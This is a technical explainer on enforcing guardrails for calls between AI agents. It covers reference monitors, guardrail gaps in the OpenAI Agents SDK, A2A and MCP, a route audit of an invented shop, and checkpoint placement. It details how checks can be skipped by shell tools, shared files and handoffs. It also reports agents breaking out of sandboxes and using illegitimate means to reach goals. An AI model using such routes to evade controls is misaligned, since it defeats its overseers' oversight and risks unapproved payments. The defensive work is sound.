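# Guardrails that cannot be bypassed: mandatory checks on calls between AI agents, and the limits of policy engines

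## Background: calls between agents, guardrails and the reference monitor

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. Organizations increasingly run several agents that have different jobs and pass work to one another. Developers place guardrails along the way. A guardrail is anything meant to stop an agent's input, output or action from breaking a rule. Many guardrails are ordinary parts of the software they check, so a call that takes a different path through that software bypasses them. Operating system designers faced the same problem in the early 1970s and responded with the reference monitor, a small component that every request has to pass. Recent work on agents has returned to this idea.

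### Agents, tool calls and an example

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. The notice covers only systems that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system. A side effect is a persistent external change that the system cannot easily undo, such as a payment or a sent email.

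A model acts on the outside world only through software that carries out the structured requests in its output. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes this exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model may return a tool call, which names one of those tools and fills in the arguments. The application's own code then runs the function and sends the result back, and the model writes an answer or makes further calls. One response can contain several calls. OpenAI's examples of what a tool might do include issuing a refund for a lost order.

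A tool call is therefore only a request until application code acts on it, and a check can be useful in that interval. Triton AI's *Tool calling*, a developer guide from UC San Diego, warns that the model "does not authorize an action" and tells programmers to check every argument and the user's permission before they run anything, but programmers decide whether to do so.

The examples below use an invented shop with three agents. The front agent reads and answers customers' messages, the records agent reads orders, and the payments agent issues refunds. Refunds above EUR 200 need a person's approval. The front agent cannot pay anyone, but it can get the payments agent to do so, and any stranger can write the text it reads.

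### Four forms of call

An inter-agent call is any act by which one agent makes another do something. The simplest form is a message, such as the front agent's request that the payments agent refund EUR 45 on a given order. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an open standard for such messages. The standard lets agents from different vendors discover one another's capabilities and manage shared tasks without access to each other's internal state. Google released the protocol in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, according to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*. The Linux Foundation's April 2026 release, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, reports that more than 150 organizations supported the protocol and that it was in production use.

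A handoff is an inter-agent call that passes control of the task to the other agent. The framework described on OpenAI's *Handoffs* page presents a handoff to the model as a tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". By default, the receiving agent sees the whole conversation so far. After a handoff in the shop, the payments agent therefore reads the customer's own words instead of relying on the front agent's account of them. A developer can choose to filter the history.

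One agent can also use another as a tool, keeping control while it waits for a result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* guide recommends this when a manager agent should stay responsible for the final reply and the specialist has a bounded job. For example, the front agent might ask the records agent for a delivery date, then continue writing.

The last form is easy to overlook because the two agents exchange no message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes memory pools, in which one agent writes a finding and another later retrieves it, and the older blackboard pattern, in which a controller watches a common store and activates agents once their preconditions hold. Suppose the shop's payments agent works through a file of pending refunds every night. Anything that can add a line to the file can then call the payments agent, and a check on messages will not detect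 the call. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, has a wider category of implicit communication that includes agents inferring each other's intentions from changes in their surroundings. Such an inference becomes a call only when the second agent acts on it.

### Advisory guardrails and enforced mediation

An advisory guardrail works only if the agent, its framework or its developer invokes it. Under enforced mediation, a call cannot take effect unless a separate component has allowed it. Product literature uses "guardrail" for both, so readers can't tell from the name which one a product provides. A guardrail is advisory if a call would still take effect when the caller's model or code ignored the check, however good the guardrail is at recognizing bad requests.

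| Check in the shop | What happens if the caller ignores it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the payments agent's instructions: no refund above EUR 200 without approval | The model issues the refund | Advisory |
| A function that the front agent's code should run before it requests a refund | The request goes out without it | Advisory |
| A check that the framework runs on the refund tool, while the agent's code can also reach the payment provider directly | The direct request succeeds | Advisory |
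| A separate service that alone can instruct the payment provider, and that checks each refund itself | No money moves | Enforced mediation |

The third row is easy to misjudge because the check is real code and runs whenever the model uses the tool, but a call that takes the second route skips it. Framework guardrails can also cover less than their names suggest. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so one configured on the payments agent would not run when the front agent hands it a task.

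Advisory guardrails are worth having because most errors are honest, and a well-placed reminder prevents many of them. But they should not be counted as security. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made this distinction about the commercial machines of their day in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Many of those machines had features for preventing mistakes, perhaps enough that any breach was likely to be deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder held that it would still be wrong to claim that such systems provided any security.

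### Anderson's reference monitor

The standard for the stronger kind of check comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defenses kept outsiders away from the machine but could not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concluded that the defense had to be part of whatever controls the running of programs. Agents resemble that user's programs because they have legitimate access and may be acting on a stranger's text.

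A reference monitor checks every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of authorized references. Anderson pictured the list as a matrix with a row for each subject (something that acts) and a column for each object (something acted upon). Each cell holds the operations that the subject may perform on the object. Because one program may act on another, subjects also appear as columns, so the 1972 matrix can already represent calls between agents. The shop's matrix would have a row for the front agent, a column for the payments agent and "request refund" in the cell where they meet.

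Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism.

- It must be tamper proof. In the shop, no agent can edit the EUR 200 limit or the code that reads it.
- It must run on every reference, without exception. The nightly refund file goes through the same check as a message does.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. A short program that compares an amount with 200 and looks up an approval could meet this requirement; a second language model that judges whether a refund seems reasonable could not.

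Anderson reasoned from the second requirement that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper proof and small enough to verify. That apparatus is now called the trusted computing base, meaning all the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. If the shop exempts its payments agent because it is an internal system, a language model becomes part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can test a language model to the standard of the third requirement.

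Anderson's own example of failure was a Honeywell machine, the HIS 635, with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always run. Counting the supervisor as the monitor would have met the requirement that the check always run, but not the requirements that the monitor be tamperproof and small enough to analyze. Testers had broken into the supervisor repeatedly, and with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. A vendor redefines the monitor in the same way when it answers a complaint about skippable guardrails by declaring the whole agent framework to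 be the monitor.

Two recent papers apply the concept to agents. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor that sits as a proxy between a model and its tools. It argues that the monitor meets each requirement because the proxy is the only path to the tool server, runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and consists of four deterministic layers, any of which can deny a call. The first claim holds only under the paper's deployment model, since an agent with another path to the tools could bypass the same proxy. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues more broadly that agents gained the functions of an operating system in about three years but almost none of its protection mechanisms. Its experiments on three deployed command-line agents found boundaries that one agent enforced and another did not. The paper concludes that any real defense must be a reference monitor outside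 the model.

Anderson also listed the concept's limits. It presupposes reliable identification of every user, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. For agents, reliable identification is the hardest of these to take for granted, because a monitor that cannot identify the calling agent cannot look up that agent's row in the matrix.

### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

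Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles three years after Anderson's study. They presented them more as warnings drawn from experience than as absolute rules. Two of the principles apply most directly to calls between agents.

Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. For agents, this means that every relevant call must go through the check, with no way around it. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the principle beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of reusing an earlier check's result to save time, since the authority behind it may have changed. In the shop, a manager's approval of one EUR 300 refund does not authorise a second one that afternoon. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should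 Employ Security Principles*, apply the same rule to language-model agents, with a check on each attempt and not only the first.

Under fail-safe defaults, a principle that the two authors credit to E. Glaser in 1965, access is denied unless a rule permits it. If the shop adds a marketing agent and nobody writes a rule for it, that agent cannot request refunds. The argument for the principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal.

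The same reasoning applies when the check itself breaks. A system fails closed if it refuses calls when the check is missing, broken or unreachable. OpenAI's Guardrails library did the opposite by default, according to its documentation as of October 2025. If a guardrail could not execute, for instance because its configuration named an invalid model, the system carried on as if nothing had triggered. A strict mode raised an error instead. Under the default, one misspelled model name would have disabled a check without stopping any traffic, which is the kind of unnoticed failure Saltzer and Schroeder described. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI now advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

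A third principle, least privilege, is that each program should have only the authority its job requires. It leads to attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow when one agent passes it to another. For example, if the front agent may request refunds only on the current customer's orders, the payments agent may not refund a different customer's order on the front agent's behalf.

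*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's request widely agreed that the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant to agents and that they need to be adapted.

### Deciding and enforcing

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as an impenetrable wall around the thing worth protecting, with a door in it and a guard at the door. Software usually splits the guard's job between two components. A policy engine applies written rules to facts about a call and returns allow or deny. An enforcement point holds the call and then releases or blocks it. When a request for a EUR 350 refund arrives in the shop, the enforcement point holds it and sends the policy engine the caller, the order, the amount, and whether an approval is on file. No approval is on file, so the engine returns deny and the enforcement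 point blocks the call.

Widely used policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar evaluate a request against policy and return a decision, but another component has to act on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) builds a whole system around this division, with one "reasoning plane" that decides and four others, for network, identity, endpoint and data, that carry out the decision.

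In Tallam's paper, "mediation" means that the system is present, observes and evaluates, usually without delaying the agent, while "enforcement" means blocking, modifying or rolling back. This usage makes sense because a system that observes every step can take earlier steps into account when it evaluates later ones. But a product could offer mediation in this sense and let every call through. Enforced mediation is stricter, since a call has no effect until the check has returned a decision.

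The call must wait for the guardrail's decision, because otherwise it may run before the guardrail can stop it. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation, input guardrails run alongside the agent by default to save time, so the model may already have used tools when a guardrail triggers. Developers who prefer safety to speed can use a blocking mode instead.

Human approval can fail in the same way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, with tiny workflows that involved no language model. One workflow put an approval request and a side effect in the same step. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action paused the branch with the request but still ran the branch with the side effect. The sixth, CrewAI, offers only review after the fact. In the shop, a single response could ask a manager to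 approve a EUR 350 refund and also call the refund tool, so the money would already be gone when the manager clicked "reject".

How often this happens depends on the model's plan. When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked a side effect, and the leak occurred every time a model produced the parallel plan. In ordinary episodes of τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault stayed latent. The shop's EUR 200 rule therefore depends on the model continuing to work this way. Khan's fix is an external gate that must admit each side effect before it happens. It blocked every violation he had measured and still released approved actions, adding about a millisecond per write. The guarantee holds only under complete mediation, which means that every path that can produce a side effect must go through the gate.

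## Listing the routes between agents and finding the checks that can be skipped

To build a gate like Khan's, you must first list the paths that lead to a side effect. Here, a route is an ordered pair of agents plus a form of call that the first can use to reach the second. The audit below finds the routes and then tests whether the check on each one could be skipped.

### The route audit

Each pair of agents is counted once in each direction, because a request from the front agent to the payments agent differs from a report going the other way. Each of n agents can call n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The shop's three agents give six pairs, and six agents would give 30. Any pair may be connected by message, by handoff, by use of one agent as a tool or by shared data. With four possible connections per pair, the shop has 24 cells to fill in and a system of six agents has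 120. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) cites a report from Amazon's cloud business that customers were reaching 17 production agents within a year. Seventeen agents would give 272 pairs and 1,088 cells. Most cells will be empty, but the auditor needs a reason for each blank.

The formula leaves out some callers. An agent that stores notes for its own later runs has a route to itself. If any agent accepts calls over a network, outsiders count too, and the simplest way to include them is to add one more agent to the list, named "anyone else". The software company Mezmo, for example, warns in its documentation that its A2A endpoints have no built-in authentication or authorization, and tells operators to protect them with network rules or a proxy. Until an operator does that, any machine that can reach an endpoint can call it.

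The auditor should fill in the cells from permissions rather than the design diagram, because a route exists if a call could use it, even if nobody intended that. Handoffs and agents used as tools appear in the code that lists each agent's tools. Message routes can be found from the network addresses each agent can reach and the credentials it holds. Shared data takes more work, because the auditor has to list, for every file, table or queue, who can write to it and who reads it and acts on it. Each pairing of a writer with a reader is a route.

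Logs can reveal a route that nobody listed, but a route missing from the logs may still exist. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance on the most common standard for connecting agents to tools, reports that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data.

For each open route, the auditor then records which check applies, who or what could skip it, and what would happen without it. The auditor has to name whatever could skip the check, which may be a model, a developer, the framework or an operator. Only enforced mediation rules out everyone on the calling side. To work out what would happen without the check, the auditor assumes it is missing and traces the call until it either changes something outside the system or ends with no effect.

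Suppose the shop runs on the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, and its developers have written three guardrails. The first screens customers' messages to the front agent. The second, an input guardrail on the payments agent, rejects any request without an order number. The third, on the refund tool, applies the EUR 200 rule. The payments agent also has the SDK's shell tool, which runs commands on its machine, so that it can read the nightly refund file.

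| Route | Check that applies | Who could omit it | If the check is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front to records, as a tool | An instruction to read only the current customer's orders | The records agent's model | A customer sees someone else's order |
| Front to payments, by message | The payments agent's input guardrail | A developer, by removing it or leaving it in parallel mode | A refund of up to EUR 200 with no order behind it |
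| Front to payments, by handoff | None in practice; the SDK skips the same guardrail | The SDK already does | The same |
| Front to payments, by the refund file | None on the lines of the file | No check to omit | The same, for every line added |
| Records to payments, by the refund file | None; nobody planned this route | No check to omit | The same |
| Records to front, by returned result | None | No check to omit | The front agent acts on text that a customer once typed into an order note |
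| Payments to front, by message | None | No check to omit | A customer hears of a refund that never happened |
| Payments to records | No route found | | |
| Payments to the payment provider, by the refund tool | The EUR 200 tool guardrail | A developer who adds a second refund tool without it | A large refund without approval |
| Payments to the payment provider, by the shell tool | None | No check to omit | The same |

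The last two rows are not pairs of agents, but they belong in the audit because a list of calls between agents leaves out the final step, where the money moves. A check at that step matters more than most of the checks in the rows above.

The guardrail that requires an order number gives a different result on each of the three routes. It runs only when the payments agent is the first agent in a run. A message starts such a run, but a handoff does not. The nightly run also starts with the payments agent, but the guardrail checks only the starting input, such as "process tonight's refunds". The agent reads the lines of the file later, and no input guardrail checks them. A developer who tested the guardrail only by sending the payments agent a message would have seen it work and missed the other two results.

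The fifth row came from the permissions, which let the records agent's account write to the folder that holds the file. This route matters because it can be combined with others. Even if the shop closed every direct route from the front agent to the payments agent, the front agent could still ask the records agent a question, and the records agent could still write a line that the payments agent obeys. An auditor therefore has to follow chains of routes as well as single ones. The shop can easily break this chain by withdrawing the write permission, which the records agent never needed.

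A returned result also counts as a call, because the front agent acts on what the records agent sends back. Returned results are easy to leave off the list of routes because they look like answers. The NSA lists implicit trust, where one agent assumes another's output is valid without verifying it, among the risks of MCP systems. It also warns that a downstream agent may mistake such output for instructions.

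### Where the OpenAI Agents SDK runs its guardrails

Output guardrails in OpenAI's SDK have the opposite limit to input guardrails. According to the documentation, they run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the payments agent makes a refund and then hands the conversation back to the front agent, which writes to the customer, an output guardrail on the payments agent never runs. Even if it did, it would be too late to stop the refund, which happens before the answer.

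Tool guardrails are better placed, because a developer attaches one directly to a tool and it runs every time an agent calls that tool, however the conversation got there. According to OpenAI, it can let the call through, replace it with a message to the model, or raise an error that stops the run. A tool guardrail can also run after the tool has finished and replace the result that the model reads. This helps keep secrets out of a conversation, but it can't undo an action the tool has already taken, such as sending a refund.

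Tool guardrails apply only to function tools, which developers write themselves and register with the SDK. They do not cover hosted tools, which OpenAI provides and runs, or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files. This is why the last row of the shop's table is blank. According to the route-by-route table in SkillShield's *The Guardrail Model*, tool guardrails do not cover handoffs either. A developer could reasonably expect them to, because a handoff looks like a tool to the model.

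The order-number guardrail does run on the message route, but it runs in parallel by default, so the refund may go through before the check finishes. The SDK's approval setting covers more routes. A tool marked as needing approval pauses the run even after a handoff or inside an agent that another agent is using as a tool. However, Khan's tests showed that a pause does not stop the other branches of a parallel plan.

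An add-on does not necessarily fill these gaps. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* documents a commercial guard that attaches to the SDK's function tools, in Python through the SDK's own tool guardrails. Arcjet's list of what the guard does not cover includes hosted tools, MCP, agents used as tools, and computer and shell tools. In the shop, the guard would check calls to the refund tool but not the front agent's questions to the records agent or calls to the shell. An auditor should ask every vendor for a list like Arcjet's.

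When a manager agent delegates to specialists, OpenAI advises developers not to rely on agent-level guardrails alone: "Put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." The advice is sound because several routes can lead to the same tool. The shop has at least four ways to start the payments agent, and all of them normally end in the refund tool. Checking the order number there would cover all four, along with any the auditor missed. Moving that check from the payments agent to the refund tool is probably the easiest improvement the shop could make.

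It still falls short of enforced mediation, because the tool guardrail runs inside the same program as the agent and can be bypassed through the shell. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which checks every tool call through a hook, a point at which the framework stops and calls outside code. The hook waits for a decision and fails closed. But Uchibeke is explicit that the check depends on the framework. His threat model assumes that the framework calls the hook, and it excludes a compromised framework.

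Policy enforcement described as "centralized" can have the same dependence. An OpenAI cookbook shows how to build an assistant for a private equity firm, with a triage agent that hands queries to specialists. It includes "centralized policy enforcement via an installable package", which each team has to install. The audit would list any team that doesn't install the package under "who could omit it".

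### What A2A and MCP leave open

A2A and MCP, the two protocols that matter most for carrying these calls, do not provide the missing check.

A2A does require authorization. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, goes through the clauses of version 1.0.1, released in May 2026. An agent must check every operation on a task against what the caller may do, before any lookup that could reveal whether the task exists. The protocol leaves the rules to each agent's own authorization model. Uchibeke notes that A2A's guide for enterprises likewise requires agents to authorize sensitive actions without specifying how.

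Version 1.0 also lets an agent pause in the middle of a task and ask for authorization. The request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. The current draft leaves the permission's scope, how long it lasts and how it can be revoked to the implementer, the credential issuer or an extension. It does forbid agents from treating the pause itself as permission. Suppose the shop's payments agent pauses over a refund of EUR 350 and a manager approves it. A2A does not tie that approval to the amount, the order or a single use, so the shop has to link the approval to those limits itself.

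An A2A request also has no field that names the operation, which limits any policy engine placed between two agents. The receiving agent works out what the caller wants from the content of the message, which is often ordinary prose. A policy engine between the front agent and the payments agent would receive a sender, a task number and a sentence such as "please sort out the kettle order", and it could not apply a rule about refunds without first interpreting the sentence. An agent can list its skills, with the permissions each one needs, in a public description called an Agent Card, but the request never includes the skill's name.

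AGNTCY suggests an extension through which the caller would declare the operation it wants. Because a caller could declare authority it does not have, AGNTCY proposes that a declaration may only narrow the caller's existing permissions, and that the receiving agent must still check the work it actually performs. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

MCP carries calls from an agent to tools, and one of those tools may be another agent. Authorization is optional in the current revision, dated July 28, 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). If a server reached over HTTP uses it, the client must send an access token with every request, and the server must verify that the token was meant for that server. This check determines whether a client may use the server within the broad permissions attached to the token. Servers that communicate over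 a program's standard input and output, as local ones often do, should take their credentials from their environment instead.

Microsoft said in April 2026 that MCP lacks a built-in point where policy is evaluated before a call runs. No step in the protocol checks whether this agent may use this tool, with these arguments, at this time. Microsoft had a reason to stress this gap, because it was introducing a toolkit to fill it. But the July revision did not close the gap either, since none of the nine major and twelve minor changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) is a policy checkpoint.

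One of the minor changes helps people who build their own. Requests over HTTP must now carry the method and tool name in their headers, so a proxy can read them without opening the body. According to Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates*, a server rejects a request whose headers and body disagree, so a caller cannot show the proxy one tool name and the server another. MCP is ahead of A2A in this respect. A proxy in the shop could tell that a request was for the refund tool, but the amount would be only in the body unless the developers also copied it into a header.

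Organizations can also control which MCP servers their staff can reach. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced that an optional extension for managing this access through a company's login system was stable. The extension usefully shortens the list of routes, but it does not check individual calls on the routes that remain. The list also goes out of date. The NSA warns that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without anyone approving the change.

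These omissions reflect the limits of a protocol, which sets the form of messages between parties that may have different rules but cannot put a component in the path of a call or make a recipient run one. The overview of Model Context Protocol that preceded the July revision listed as a principle that users must consent before any tool runs, but stated that MCP "itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". An auditor should therefore never accept "we use A2A" or "we use MCP" as an entry in the column for checks.

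### Why good behavior is not a barrier

The blanks in the shop's table matter even if the agents have never misused those routes, because a record of good behavior applies only to the model that produced it. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

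Most of those scenarios could be solved only by leaving the sandbox, so the figures do not predict how often a shop's agent would stray. They do show that the rate varies between models. A team that relies on its model to leave a route alone can therefore strengthen or weaken that protection by changing the model, even if its policy stays the same. If the agent has no credential for the route, the route stays closed whichever model is running.

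An agent that isn't hostile can also misuse its authority. AGNTCY cites evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents pursued a legitimate goal by illegitimate means, and it blames the practice of granting authority to the agent as a whole instead of to the task. The shop's payments agent, for example, might use the shell because the refund tool returned an error and a customer was waiting. Instructing the agent not to do this helps, but in Microsoft's tests, rules that existed only in the prompt failed in more than a quarter of adversarial cases.

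### The case for advisory guardrails

Advisory guardrails are still useful. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists guardrails as part of an agent's instructions. This is the weakest sense of the word, but also the easiest kind of protection to add, because a sentence in a prompt takes a minute to write and needs no new service. A small model that screens messages before a large one starts work can also save money by stopping pointless runs early.

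These guardrails can also catch problems that a stricter check misses. Microsoft's toolkit governs an agent's actions and leaves the model's text to a separate content filter. Suppose the front agent writes to a customer, "We will refund you EUR 350 tomorrow." The shop has now promised a refund, but the agent has called no tool, so a check on the refund tool can't block the message. An output guardrail on the front agent could catch it before it went out. Or suppose the customer complained about a kettle and the agent entered the order number for a toaster. Both orders are real and both amounts are below the limit, but a guardrail that reads the conversation might notice the mismatch.

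An advisory guardrail can often get a mistake like that corrected immediately. When an SDK tool guardrail rejects a call with a message, the agent can read the reason, ask the customer which order they meant and try again.

Advisory guardrails can make a system feel safer than it is, so that people stop looking for the open routes. The audit deals with this if the auditor is strict about the last column, which records what happens without the guardrail. An advisory guardrail is listed in the table under its own name, but the outcome in that column has to be acceptable to the shop. By that test, an advisory check is enough for the message from the payments agent to the front agent, where the worst outcome is a wrong statement that someone can correct. It is not enough for any row that ends in a refund, or for the first row, where a customer could see a stranger's address and the shop could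 not undo the disclosure.

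## Placing the checkpoint and closing every other route

The shop's audit left several rows where a missing check would let money move, and each needs a check that the calling agent cannot skip. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the same decision function gives the same protection inside the application, in a proxy or in a central gateway, as long as every call with a side effect passes through it and the policy stays out of the agent's reach. That condition is hard to meet. A check inside the agent's own program meets it only while the rest of that program behaves correctly, whereas a check elsewhere can meet it even when the agent misbehaves, but only if the agent has no route around it.

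### Five places for a check

A check can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, from an ordinary tool call to a job left with the machine's scheduler, and worked out which paths a control could check from each of several positions. The table below compares five positions, starting with the one that depends most on the calling agent.

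| Position | Information available there | Who could remove or skip the check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework hook | Tool name, arguments, conversation | The developer, the framework, or any code in the agent's process | A separate integration for each framework |
| Proxy beside the agent (sidecar) | Requests the agent sends or receives over the network | A compromised agent, for its own outgoing calls | One proxy per agent |
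| Shared gateway | Full requests from many agents, and running totals across them | Its operators, or a caller with another route | An extra network step and a shared point of failure |
| Called agent's entrance | Requests to that agent, and that agent's own records | The called agent or its operators, but not the caller | A check to maintain for every agent |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, addresses contacted | The machine's administrators | Hard to express business rules |

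A framework hook has the most information about a call. The Open Agent Passport, the hook Uchibeke describes, uses a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as a maximum per payment. Before each tool call, the hook checks the call's name and arguments against the credential and a set of written rules. In the shop, it could check a refund against the EUR 200 limit and return a reason that the agent can explain to the customer.

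Uchibeke, who founded the company that operates the system, tested it in a public contest where people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers. The attempts succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 succeeded under a restrictive one. This contrast shows that people who had persuaded the model still could not get past the rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules can separate good transfers from bad ones, because the restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of USD 0, so an honest transfer would also have failed.

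Hooks add little delay. The Passport took a median of 53 ms to make a decision, and Microsoft reports that its own toolkit evaluates rules in less than 0.1 ms. But Microsoft says the toolkit runs "in the same process" as the agent, so anything that controls the process also controls the check. In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, enforcement inside the framework reliably covers five of the 15 paths. For example, it covers the launch of a subprocess, but not what a background process does after the tool call has returned.

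A sidecar is a separate proxy that runs beside one application and handles its network traffic. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes sidecars for agents because they sit outside the agent's code, so the same security layer can serve agents built on different models and frameworks without changing them. A sidecar can't check calls that stay inside the agent's program, and the agent may be able to interfere with the sidecar.

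A shared gateway is a separate service that carries calls for many agents. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes an "agent mesh" that handles tool calls, data access and messages between agents. The mesh can allow each one, block it, remove part of its content or send it to a person. Because it handles calls from many agents, it can also set limits for them as a group, such as a total budget or a maximum number of times they may pass a task on.

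Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype on three scenarios. In 25 runs of each, they deliberately showed every agent the descriptions of all the tools, including those it had no permission to use. The agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 forbidden actions, and the mesh blocked all of them. The mesh therefore applied its rules correctly to the calls it received, but because the prototype ran as a single process, the results do not show that a gateway would stop an agent trying to go around it. They state that the figures are not a security evaluation. They leave open whether a real mesh should consist of gateways, framework hooks or something else, but insist that all access the policy covers must pass through the mesh.

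The caller doesn't control a check at the called agent's own entrance. A2A already requires the called agent to authorize requests. At the payments agent's entrance, a check can look up the order and the approval in the shop's records instead of relying on what the front agent wrote. It has no access to the conversation that led to the request unless the caller sends it, and it doesn't cover anything that arrives another way, such as a line in the refund file. The check also has to be a separate component, because if the payments agent's model decides whether to accept a request, the guardrail is advisory again.

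The operating system lies beneath all of these positions. A program can open a file, start another program or connect to a network only by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system's core, the kernel. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a monitor for coding agents that holds these calls until it has decided whether to allow them. A list of 60 standing permissions settles most requests. A language model judges the few that neither the list nor an earlier decision covers, based on how safe they are and how necessary they are for the task.

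In 340 staged attacks, the monitor reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. On ordinary tasks, it caused 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. It added 47 seconds and USD 0.0036 per task.

Joos and Pradel included the language model because fixed rules alone were too strict. When they removed it and denied everything outside the standing permissions, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its ordinary tasks, down from 72.94%. Coding tasks are open-ended, but Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. The shop's payments agent is closer to that case, since it needs only a few files and very few network destinations. Fixed rules would also keep a second language model out of the trusted computing base.

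A system call gives little detail about what a program is doing, though. It can show that the program connected to the payment provider, but not that it asked for EUR 350 on a toaster order. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents its own system for this level, notes that existing operating system controls restrict resources instead of actions, and that their errors confuse agents. AgentBouncer reduces this confusion by adding an explanation to the tool's output when it denies something.

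Checks at different positions can cover each other's gaps. Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions, which used four of their 15 paths, through several working deployments. A framework check combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which included writing files and starting processes. ActPlane, which works in the kernel, covered seven of those eight but missed every tool call. Both missed a message sent by UDP, a simpler alternative to the usual TCP connection, but another deployment stopped it by blocking direct network traffic. No run combined all three, but the results suggest that together they would have covered all 15 actions. More checks above the kernel would not have covered them all, because five of the 15 paths cross no checkpoint there.

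### Which side of a call should check it

The documentation for Istio, a widely used service mesh, is unusually clear about what a sidecar can guarantee. A service mesh is a layer of proxies that handles traffic between the parts of a large application. In Istio's sidecar mode, the proxy runs in the same pod as the application. A pod is a group of containers that share a network address and are managed as a unit by Kubernetes, the system that runs them. Network rules in the pod redirect the application's traffic through the proxy.

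Istio's *Security Best Practices* describes a "minimal security boundary" between an application and its sidecar proxy. Because the two share a network and can share other resources, the application may be able to remove the rules that redirect its traffic to the proxy, or alter, stop or replace the proxy itself. The redirection also handles only TCP, and operators can exclude some ports from it. Istio therefore captures outgoing traffic on a best-effort basis. Istio's *Security Model* advises readers to assume that anyone who compromises an application has also compromised its sidecar, including the private key that proves the application's identity.

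Incoming traffic is better protected than outgoing traffic. Apart from a few excluded ports, Istio sends all incoming TCP traffic for a pod through that pod's proxy, which applies the pod's policies before forwarding it. The caller runs in a different pod and can't tamper with this proxy. Istio commits to this boundary, stating that "a client may not bypass another pod's sidecar."

Suppose the shop runs the front agent and the payments agent in separate pods and requires an order number on every refund request. A compromised front agent may be able to avoid this rule if its own sidecar applies it. Disabling that sidecar doesn't help if the payments agent's sidecar applies the rule, because the request still arrives at a sidecar the front agent doesn't control.

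The payments agent's call to the payment provider is harder, because the receiving side belongs to another company that doesn't know the shop's EUR 200 rule. The shop's only sidecar on this route is the payments agent's own, which the agent may be able to bypass. For outgoing traffic, Istio recommends an egress gateway, a separate proxy through which traffic leaves the system, combined with a Kubernetes network policy that limits where each pod can connect. The network then blocks requests that bypass the application's sidecar.

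The network policy stops the payments agent from going around the gateway. The gateway is still needed because the network policy can allow or block the provider's address but cannot check the amount of a refund.

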